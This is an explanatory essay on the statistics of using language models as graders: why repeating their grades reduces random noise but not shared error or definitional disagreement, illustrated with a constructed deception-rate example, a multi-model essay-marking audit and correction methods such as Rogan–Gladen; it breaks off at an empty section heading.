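# Whether repeated grading by language models converges to a true rate when the graded property is ill-defined

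## What repeated grading measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. When each task has one correct answer, as in arithmetic or multiple choice, a short program can score the results. But many properties, such as whether a reply is helpful, biased or deceptive, have no answer key, so someone has to read each reply to judge it. A benchmark may require thousands of these readings per system, and benchmark designers now give much of this work to language models, which are then called graders or, in much of the literature, "LLM judges".

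The grader receives one output at a time (an item) and a rubric, the written criteria it must apply. It returns a label such as "yes" or "no", or a score on a scale. The designers use the labels to compute a rate, the share of items that have the property. For example, they might report that a system deceives users in 16% of test conversations.

A language model samples its text from a probability distribution, so the same grader can label the same transcript "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The standard remedy is to grade everything several times and average the results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to grade 200 items per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow compared with the full spread between systems, but about as wide as the typical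 gap between neighbours in the ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) used as many as fifty gradings per question. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once.

Repetition makes the number steadier. What the steady number estimates is much less clear when the property, like deception, has no settled definition.

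### More items and more grades

Two kinds of sampling lie behind a rate. The designers pick some items out of all those they might have used, and the grader then produces one or more grades for each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for the closely related case of a model that answers test questions, and the algebra carries over to a grader that scores outputs. Each score is the sum of a mean, specific to the item, and a random part that averages to zero. With *n* items and *K* grades of each, the variance of the overall average is

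(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *V* is the variance of the item means and *W* is the average variance among repeated grades of one item. More items shrink both terms. More grades shrink only the second, and once *W*/*K* is small beside *V*, further repetition does almost nothing. In Miller's worked case, with yes/no scores and item means spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second draw per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of draws can cut it by more than two thirds.

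Averaging over repeated draws can still let researchers detect much smaller differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found across many benchmarks that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated draws usually accounts for most of the uncertainty about the difference in their scores.

When one grader repeatedly grades a fixed set of items with the same prompt and settings, and each grade is an independent draw, the law of large numbers applies. The mean grade for each item converges to the grader's expected score for that item, which is the average over infinitely many repetitions. The rate over the whole set converges to the average of these expected scores.

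The conditions for convergence can fail in practice. Anand's software gateway stored earlier responses and served them again, so 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first byte-identical. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the graders were almost perfectly consistent. Even when the conditions hold, they limit what repetition measures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated grading with a fixed prompt measures only the noise of sampling from the model, not the effect of how the instruction is phrased. Rewording the rubric changes the expected score by an amount that can't be estimated from the earlier gradings.

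The derivation does not use the graded property. A grader that answered "yes" for every transcript longer than 500 words would also have an expected score, and its average would equal that score after one pass.

### The parts of a single grade

To connect the expected score with the property, it helps to write one grade as a sum:

grade = property value + shared error + random error

For a yes/no property, the property value is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if not. Random error varies between repetitions and averages to zero. Shared error is the same in every repetition, so averaging doesn't remove it. The expected score is the property value plus the shared error.

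Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that the average of many height readings converges to a person's true height if the ruler is unbiased. If the ruler is missing a centimetre at the end, the average of a thousand readings is wrong by a centimetre. Self-reported heights can also be biased. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men by more, and collecting many such reports would not correct the error.

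Metrology, the science of measurement, makes the same distinction. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably across replicate measurements. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) extends the distinction from quantities such as length and weight to category labels, using the term *systematic examination error*.

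JCGM defines random error relative to the average that infinitely many replicates would give. That average is the expected score, which researchers can estimate from the grades alone, but finding the shared error requires a reference value from another source. Suppose a grader labels a transcript deceptive in 30% of gradings. If the transcript is not deceptive, its property value is 0 and the shared error is +0.3. If it is deceptive, the property value is 1 and the shared error is −0.7. The grader returns the same labels in both cases, with the same random errors around the same mean, so more repetitions would not help researchers determine which case is true.

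Shared error is large even when the graded property is very well defined. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven openly available models judge whether responses agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. On the half of the test where correct and incorrect responses were equally common, ten grades carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades, depending on the model. This effective number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of grades and *ρ* is the correlation between two grades of the same item. As *N* grows, it approaches 1/*ρ*, which was below two for every model on that half of the test. The models were small by current standards, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but within that range the correlation showed no clear relation to size.

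This is consistent with the limit result because the two concern different quantities. Ten grades can estimate a grader's expected score on an item quite well, but they add little information about the item's true label, because a grader that misreads an item once tends to misread it again.

Different graders can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one automated grader made with high confidence. Language models that judged the same items repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper offers is that the criterion's wording clearly supported one answer, but the human label differed. If so, some of the counted errors are disagreements between the rubric and the people who labelled the items.

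Other errors are specific to one grader. Anand isolated the tendency of particular graders to favour particular systems. Using more graders reduces this error, but grading more items does not. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, a single current grader scoring against a rubric could not reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8, however many items it graded. Comparing two systems head-to-head largely removed this limit, so it comes from the scoring format and does not apply to language-model graders in general.

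Treating a grade as a property value plus some error assumes that there is a fact about whether the item has the property. Metrologists treat that assumption with care even for physical quantities. According to the notes in JCGM's *true quantity value* entry, a definition never contains complete detail, so one approach to measurement uses a set of true values consistent with the definition instead of a single one. For a person's height, the set is tiny once the definition specifies whether to include hair and shoes. JCGM calls the resulting spread definitional uncertainty and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity. Only a change in the definition can alter it, however good the instrument.

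### Four ways a property can be ill-defined

An instruction is ambiguous when it permits several distinct readings and gives too little information to choose among them. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who must classify the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" as derogatory or not. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may read it as a slur from the Second World War. Both have followed the instruction correctly, and more context about the speaker would show which meaning was intended.

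A term is vague when it has a single meaning but no sharp boundary. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish vague instructions, which do not indicate where to draw the line, from ambiguous ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "tall", a word everybody understands even though there is no height at which a person becomes tall. The paper adds that a term can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a rubric specifies emotional harm, it can be unclear whether a given case is serious enough to count.

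Some properties are ill-defined because people dispute their meaning. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of fairness, which they call essentially contested because people understand it in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. One person may think a fair lending rule ignores group membership, while another thinks it produces similar outcomes across groups. Rubric writers can fix an ambiguous term by stating which sense they mean. If they do the same for a disputed concept like fairness, raters will know what to apply, but people who hold the other view will still deny that the benchmark measures fairness.

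Some properties have several parts with no agreed weights. Socioeconomic status depends on income, wealth, education and occupation, among other things, and Jacobs and Wallach observe that there are arbitrarily many ways to combine them. An artist with a fortune but almost no income can rank high if the formula favors wealth and low if it favors income. Similarly, whether a short, correct answer is more helpful than a long, patient one with one mistake depends on how much weight accuracy gets relative to thoroughness.

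An ill-defined property often won't produce unstable grades. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how a language model, given a term with several possible meanings, tends to settle on one without the deliberation people would use, and they discuss graders as an example. A grader that settles on the same meaning every time will return the same label every time, even on an item about which careful people disagree.

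### A thousand transcripts

In a constructed example, a team has 1,000 transcripts of conversations between users and an AI assistant and wants to know what share are deceptive. In 100 of them, the assistant tells an outright lie to gain something, which is deceptive under any reasonable definition. Another 700 contain nothing suspicious. The remaining 200 are borderline items, which count as deceptive under some reasonable definitions but not others. In one, a user asks what a phone plan costs, and the assistant gives the correct monthly price but leaves out the cancellation fee. This transcript probably counts as deceptive if a misleading impression is enough, but not if the definition requires a false statement.

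Two graders grade the set, and both are right on every clear item. On a borderline item, grader A returns "yes" 30% of the time and grader B 90% of the time, independently on each pass. A's expected count is 100 + 60 = 160, and B's is 100 + 180 = 280.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected "yes" labels on 100 clear cases | 100 | 100 |
| Expected "yes" labels on 200 borderline items | 60 | 180 |
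| Rate to which the grades converge | 16% | 28% |
| Standard error from repetition, one pass | 0.65 points | 0.42 points |
| Standard error from repetition, fifty passes | 0.09 points | 0.06 points |

For A, the variance of the count in one pass is 200 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42, so the standard deviation is about 6.5 transcripts, or 0.65 percentage points. Averaging fifty passes divides this by the square root of fifty. The team now has two very precise numbers that lie 12 points apart, a gap more than a hundred times its own standard error. More passes would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

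The figures in the table apply if the team is interested only in these 1,000 transcripts. If the transcripts are instead a random sample of all the assistant's conversations, A's standard error is 1.16 points with one pass and 0.97 with fifty, because most of the uncertainty comes from which transcripts were sampled. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but with the same mix of cases it would not bring A and B closer together.

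Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies, doesn't help either. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise, since it can change the expected score. At a temperature of zero, a grader that answers in a single word would always return its likelier label. A would then reject every borderline item and score 10%, while B would accept every one and score 30%. The noise would be gone, but the gap between the graders would grow from 12 points to 20. Averaging the two graders' original expected scores gives 22%, which is the expected score of a panel made up of A and B, and a panel of different graders would have a different one.

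The example favors repetition by assuming that A's verdict on each borderline item can change between passes. A grader could reach the same 16% by always accepting 60 particular borderline items and always rejecting the other 140, in which case every pass would give the same result. The strong correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured suggest that real graders are often closer to this second pattern, at least on the task they studied.

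The scores became more reliable between the first pass and the fiftieth, but their construct validity remained in doubt. In measurement theory, reliability is the extent to which scores repeat when the measurement is repeated, and construct validity is the extent to which they reflect the named property (the "construct") and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to statistical precision and validity to the absence of bias. They insist that validity is a matter of degree and that researchers have to support it with several kinds of evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies both concepts to language models as graders. Scores can be highly reliable and still have very poor validity. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline that labels a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one definite label, and any two competent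 raters will agree on it, but the results still mislead if the list is poor.

A's grades are highly reliable when averaged over enough passes, but there are five main views of what its 16% estimates. The first is that it estimates the true rate of deception, because enough careful repetition removes the error that matters. The second is that it is a biased estimate of that rate, which a sample of human labels can correct. The third is that the rubric defines the property, so 16% is the rate of deception in this benchmark's sense of the word. The fourth, which puts validity first, is that the figure has no established meaning until someone has defined deception and shown that the grades track it. The fifth is that deception has no single true rate in these transcripts, so 16% is one value within the range that reasonable definitions allow.

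## The view that enough repetition gives the rate

The case for repetition starts from random error. A grader may miss a sentence in a long transcript on one run and catch it on the next. If such errors raise the grade as often as they lower it, averaging cancels them, even if nobody knows what caused them.

Defenders of repetition can extend this argument to vague properties. In the example above, Grader A calls the phone-plan transcript deceptive in 30% of its runs. Defenders could take this to mean that the transcript is a weak case of deception, with 0.3 measuring how weak. On this view, a single run loses that information because it must return "yes" or "no", and repeated runs recover it. The average over all the transcripts is then a rate in which clear cases of deception count fully and doubtful ones count in part.

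Two older bodies of theory, one about exams and one about juries, seem to guarantee that this works.

### The true score

A pupil who sits equivalent exams on different days gets different marks, and nobody can observe the mark she deserves. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. In their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick defined the true score as the expected value of the observed score, the average over infinitely many repetitions of the same measurement on the same person. The errors average to zero by definition, because any consistent bias is part of the true score.

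In this sense, a transcript's true score is the expected score from a particular grader, so the average of that grader's repeated scores converges to it. But the score is "true" only for that grader. A pupil with bad handwriting has a lower true score with an examiner who deducts marks for it than with one who ignores it.

Test theory also predicts how fast repetition helps. Reliability, in this theory, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between true scores, and it equals the correlation between two gradings of the same items. If one grade has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* grades has reliability

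*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. With *r* = 0.58, five grades give a reliability of 2.9 / 3.32, or about 0.87, and ten give 0.93. Several passes can therefore make a grader look excellent even if it looks mediocre on one.

Published evaluations use this reasoning. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested language models on a spacecraft-trajectory competition and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 of GPT-5's solutions five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the five-run mean, exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. This match isn't an independent test, because the standard calculation of the second figure makes the same assumption as the formula. The paper concluded that the averaged score was a robust and stable metric. The score is stable, but all five runs used one model with the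 same instructions, so the calculation could not detect an error that Gemini makes every time.

### The jury theorem

When grades are yes/no labels, a team can take a majority vote instead of an average. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for voting in 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states it, if each voter does better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each vote is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes, 90% with nine, and about 98% with twenty-five. If every run of a grader counts as a voter, a few more calls turn a cheap, fallible grader into a nearly perfect one.

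The theorem has three conditions. First, the question must have a correct answer, or "right 70% of the time" has no meaning. Second, each voter must be right more often than wrong. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time, so adding voters like these makes the majority less accurate. Third, the votes must be independent given the correct answer. If we already know that a transcript is deceptive, learning that the first run got it wrong should not make us think the second is more likely to be wrong.

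### How noisy single grades are

Single scores contain substantial noise, which repetition is meant to remove. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 questions on a ten-point scale, fifty times per answer. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance. Reliability is probably higher in ordinary use. The answers in this study were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the variance when the answers hardly differ.

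The same models also chose the better answer in each pair, again fifty times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority, but this varied widely between questions. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about three questions in ten, while on eight of the 29 more than a fifth of its verdicts went against its majority. Verdicts were mostly stable on factual questions, but not on coding, writing and reasoning questions. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

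In the paper, the majority verdict from eleven trials matched the majority from all fifty with 95% probability. This figure measures agreement with the grader's own long-run verdict. It does not show that eleven trials are enough for a correct verdict, because a grader that was wrong every time would match its own majority after one trial.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested whether repetition also brings grades closer to human labels. They ran three openly available models three times each on three benchmarks, including SummaC, a collection of machine-written summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. The models often gave different verdicts across runs. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, self-agreement on SummaC was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen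 3. Self-agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Taking the majority of the three runs helped all three models on SummaC:

| Grader | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

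This is the best evidence for the view among these studies because it uses human labels for comparison rather than the grader's own average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority vote beat the best of the three single runs. Grading with random sampling turned off did slightly worse than a typical single run. So the variation between runs contained useful information, as defenders of repetition expect.

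The gains are small, though. If accuracy were the same on every summary and the votes were independent, taking the majority of three votes would raise DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 69.8% to about 78% and Qwen 3's from 79.4% to about 89%. The observed gains were 2.5 and 1.2 points, so the models evidently repeated most of their errors from one run to the next.

### Errors that come back

How much the repeated errors matter follows from a short calculation. Let each grade differ from the correct value by an error with variance *s*², and let the errors in any two grades of the same item have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *k* errors contains *k* terms of *s*², one for each grade, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of grades. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the mean error:

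*s*²[(1 − *r*)/*k* + *r*]

If *r* is zero, the variance is *s*²/*k*, which approaches zero as *k* grows. Otherwise only the first term shrinks, and the variance cannot fall below *rs*². At *r* = 0.5, ten grades reduce it to 0.55*s*² and a million grades to about 0.5*s*².

Dividing the floor *rs*² by this whole expression gives *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which has the same form as the Spearman–Brown formula. In test theory, *r* is the correlation between grades and whatever persists across repetitions counts as true score, whereas here *r* is the correlation between errors and whatever persists is error. A team can calculate the correlation between grades from the grades alone, but it needs correct labels to calculate the correlation between errors.

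In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same grader several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons with known answers, and estimated the correlation between its errors. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for a series of MiniMax models. Even at the MiniMax values, repetition can remove at most about a third of the error variance. They also predicted the accuracy of juries made up of these repeated samples. The median prediction error was 7.8 percentage points when they assumed the errors were independent and 0.8 points when they used the measured correlation.

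The smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, also fails the theorem's competence condition. It was right on 46.3% of the comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If every vote had been independent with a 46.3% chance of being right, five votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. Accuracy barely moved because 46.3% is an average over very different comparisons, most of which the model gets right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. As the number of repeats grows, the accuracy of the majority vote converges to the share of comparisons on which the grader's more likely answer is right.

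Using different graders instead of repeating the same one helps, but much less than the number of graders suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority label from 100 people who had already labelled it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns were predicted to be right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best single model beat the panel.

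Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature did not change the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies also made little difference, since the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found weaker dependence in a panel of ten openly available models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders. Across 68 smaller panels drawn from the same models, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. Varying the prompts, model families and training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors in that study either.

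Part of this correlation may come from how the labels are defined. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 pairs, all nine models rejected the human majority's answer, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, a model answered "contradiction" where most people saw none. The models may all apply that label more broadly than the annotators do, in which case the errors are partly a disagreement about meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

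### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

The most detailed test of the error that remains after repeated grading comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied to language models the checks that exam boards use on human markers. It is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, but the evidence for that timing comes from the author's own records.

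Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the official scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays. The provider withdrew the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, from the author's account midway through the study. Each model marked every essay at least three times, and all models used the same rubric within each language.

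The models differed widely in severity, how high or low they tend to mark. Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays and don't identify the markers, so whether a model marked above or below them means little. The spread between models doesn't depend on the human scores. Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a grader, would not have revealed the problem. All twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, and Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 even though their marks differed by 149 points on average.

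Sunkavalli then divided the variance of the Portuguese scores by source:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Severity of the grader | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader's leaning on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Grader's leaning on particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
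| Variation between repeats | 1,877 | 7.8% |

A team can calculate from these figures what it would gain from repetition. The target here is the average mark that graders of this kind would give an essay. A single mark from one grader misses it because of the grader's severity, the grader's leanings and random variation. The four variances add up to 9,641, and the typical error is the square root, about 98 points. Endless repetition by the same grader would remove only the 1,877 due to random variation, leaving 7,764 and a typical error of about 88 points. Averaging three marks already reduces the error to 92. In the earlier formula, *r* is 0.81.

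One mark from each of twelve graders would do far better, with a typical error of about 28 points, if the twelve can be treated as random draws from a wider population of graders. But that error is measured from the graders' own average, which was 88 points below the human reference (the match with the other 88 is a coincidence). Measured from the human reference, the typical grader's three-mark mean had an error of 191 points. The variance figures above imply that unlimited further marking would reduce that error by about two points.

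Nine of the twelve graders reached the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 with one mark, and the other three reached it with two. Much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, which Sunkavalli had set to 0.7. Lowering it to zero made the marks more repeatable and moved no grader's average by more than 9 points, so each model's severity is stable under a given rubric.

Human markers also differ in severity, and the English essays allow a comparison because two trained raters had marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33%. Eleven models will spread wider than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was still 8 to 15 times larger. All eleven models were harsher than the trained raters on all four sets, by about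 19% of the range on average, and averaging across the models would not remove that shared harshness. On three of the four sets, even the most accurate model was further from the human marks than the two raters were from each other.

Severity also depends on details that a benchmark report may omit, such as the model version. In each of five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, the average mark changed by more than chance would explain. It fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. A school that made such a switch would see its pupils' marks fall or rise with no change in the essays. Sunkavalli had predicted that these shifts would leave agreement with human scores unchanged, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases.

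Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the graders from lenient to harsh in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but changed it more in English (0.56). In an exploratory test, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted some graders by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores. Endless repetition with any one of these rubrics would have converged, but to a different average for each rubric.

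When Sunkavalli corrected for severity and ranked the graders again by agreement with humans, no change in the ranking was larger than chance could produce, though the test could only have detected large changes. The audit therefore does not show that severity affects every use of the marks.

After the registered analysis, Sunkavalli tried calibrating each grader on a few essays with human scores. This is the simplest relative of the correction formulas that the next view relies on. Subtracting a grader's average deviation on ten essays cut the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167. Using a hundred essays brought it to 160, and fitting a straight line instead of a constant brought it to 154. Ten human scores thus reduced the error by more than ten times as much as endless repetition could. After that the gains stopped, because the graders also disagreed with the human scores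 essay by essay, and on some of the essay sets their severity changed with the quality of the writing.

The remaining error matters wherever essays are graded pass or fail. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed under the original Nova Lite. Calibration on a hundred essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the pupils would still get the wrong result.

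### A vote on the transcripts

Graders A and B from the constructed example show how the jury theorem applies when the correct answer depends on the definition. They differed only on the 200 borderline transcripts, where A returned "yes" in 30% of its runs and B in 90%. Suppose the team takes a majority vote over each grader's repeats instead of averaging them.

| Votes per transcript | Rate from grader A | Rate from grader B | Gap |
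|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 12.0 points |
| 3 | 14.3% | 29.4% | 15.1 points |
| 11 | 11.6% | 30.0% | 18.4 points |
| Endless | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 points |

Adding more rounds of votes moves the results toward the same two rates that a temperature of zero gives, and each extra round costs money and widens the gap between them.

If deception requires a false statement, and no borderline transcript contains one, the correct rate is 10% and A's vote matches it. B is then right only 10% of the time on those transcripts, so voting drives its accuracy there to zero. If a misleading impression is enough, and all 200 transcripts create one, the correct rate is 30% and voting makes A less accurate. The theorem holds in both cases, but it can't be applied until someone specifies which answer is correct, and the votes contain no information about that.

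The same problem arises if we treat A's 30% as a measure of how deceptive the phone-plan transcript is. B's figure would be 90%, and if deception comes in degrees, at most one of these figures can be right.

### When repetition is enough

The view is correct for some properties, such as whether the assistant mentioned the cancellation fee anywhere in a long conversation. That question has a definite answer, and a grader's mistakes will mostly be oversights. Suppose the grader spots the fee in 80% of runs when it is there, never reports one when it isn't, and overlooks it independently each time. A majority vote over enough runs will then be right on every transcript. Averaging the grades would converge to 0.8 for each transcript that mentions the fee, which would put the rate a fifth too low. Whether to vote or average depends on the kind of error, which has to be learned from something other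 than the grades.

A rate can also be right when many of the individual labels are wrong, as long as the shared errors cancel across the whole set, with as many false alarms as misses. If the team's definition of deception happened to cover exactly 60 of the 200 borderline transcripts, the correct rate would be 16%, and A's average would match it even though A's labels didn't identify which 60 they were. But the team would need correct labels for at least a sample to know that the errors cancel.

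Repetition is more reliable for measuring differences. If a grader is equally harsh on two systems, it will still measure the gap between them correctly, and more repeats will make that measurement more precise. This doesn't hold if the grader favours one of the systems, as Anand's audit found some graders do. Checking whether a grader has changed is easier still, because the quantity being measured is the grader's own expected score. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five version shifts with a probability of at least 86%.

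The best defense of this view is to repeat the grading under more varied conditions. A team can vary the order of the answers, the wording of the rubric and the grader itself, so that errors that stay fixed within one setup become random across many. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Averaging over many such prompts would remove the dependence on any one of them, but it would not remove the errors that all the prompts and graders share, which the panels described above suggest are considerable.

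When graders understand the property differently, averaging across them can also produce a score for a standard that none of them applied. *MÖVE* compared three graders on whether answers were faithful to a source text. Scores for the same answer varied more than twice as much between graders as between repeats by one grader. GPT-4o Mini, which averaged 0.82, tended to reject an answer unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted answers that a reader could infer from the source. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.90. Pooling the three would give a steadier score somewhere in between.

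## The view that human labels can correct the rate

The second view holds that repeated grading won't fix a grader's wrong rate, but that a team can correct it using human labels. People label a sample of the outputs, and the team compares their labels with the grades and adjusts the rate for the errors it finds. The calibration step in the essay audit was a crude version of this method.

On the strongest version of this view, a grader does not have to be accurate to be useful. If it gave the wrong label every time, the team could reverse every label and have perfect results. A grader is useless only if its labels have no connection with the property. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly found that keeping the weak graders in a panel and fitting the whole panel to a set of labelled comparisons usually worked better than dropping them, because their biases could be learned from the labelled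 data.

### From the raw rate to the corrected rate

A grader can wrongly answer "no" for items that have the property and "yes" for items that don't. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of items with the property that it labels "yes", and its specificity (Sp) is the share of items without the property that it labels "no".

Let *θ* be the true rate and *p* the rate of "yes" labels. Some of those labels are correct detections, which make up Se × *θ* of all items. The others are false alarms, which make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − *θ*). So

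*p* = Se × *θ* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = (Se + Sp − 1) × *θ* + (1 − Sp), and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader. It is 0 for a grader that labels items "yes" equally often whether or not they have the property, and the formula then divides by zero.

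Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for language-model graders. In their example, a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so its reported rate *p* is related to the true rate *θ* by *p* = 0.6*θ* + 0.3. If the true rate is 10%, the grader reports 36%, because most of its "yes" labels are false alarms. If the true rate is 90%, it reports 84%, because misses outnumber false alarms. The two errors cancel only at a true rate of 75%. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so calling the grader simply lenient or strict would be wrong. The grader also shrinks differences between systems by the factor *J* (0.6 here), so a true gap of 80 points appears as 48.

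Lee and colleagues simulated this grader at 21 true rates, with 1,000 graded items and 200 human labels each time. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the crossing point. The interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time. They also tried the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes as labels, the correction moved the average bias in the win rate towards zero for all six models.

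### Subtracting the average mistake

A simpler correction does not need sensitivity and specificity at all. The team grades everything, then checks on the labelled sample how far the grader's rate exceeds the human rate, and subtracts the excess. This is prediction-powered inference. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

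*p* − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ* − *Y*)

where *m* is the number of labelled items, *Ŷ* is the grader's label for an item (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and *Y* is the human label. If a grader reports 36% on the full set, and on the labelled sample it says "yes" 26 points more often than the people do, the corrected rate is 10%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it using the grades, with a weight that depends on how informative they are. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is simply the human rate. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has a smaller variance than plain prediction-powered inference, which has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

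A different advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it can work with a labelled sample that has the wrong mix of cases. Suppose the true rate in the test set is 50%, but the team labels an older collection where it is 25%. The example grader reports 60% on the test set and 45% on the older collection, which is 20 points too high. Subtracting those 20 points from 60% gives 40%, which is 10 points too low. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it uses only the grader's error rates on each class of item. Lee and colleagues show that this holds whenever those error rates are the same in both collections, which is a demanding condition.

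### How many labels the correction needs

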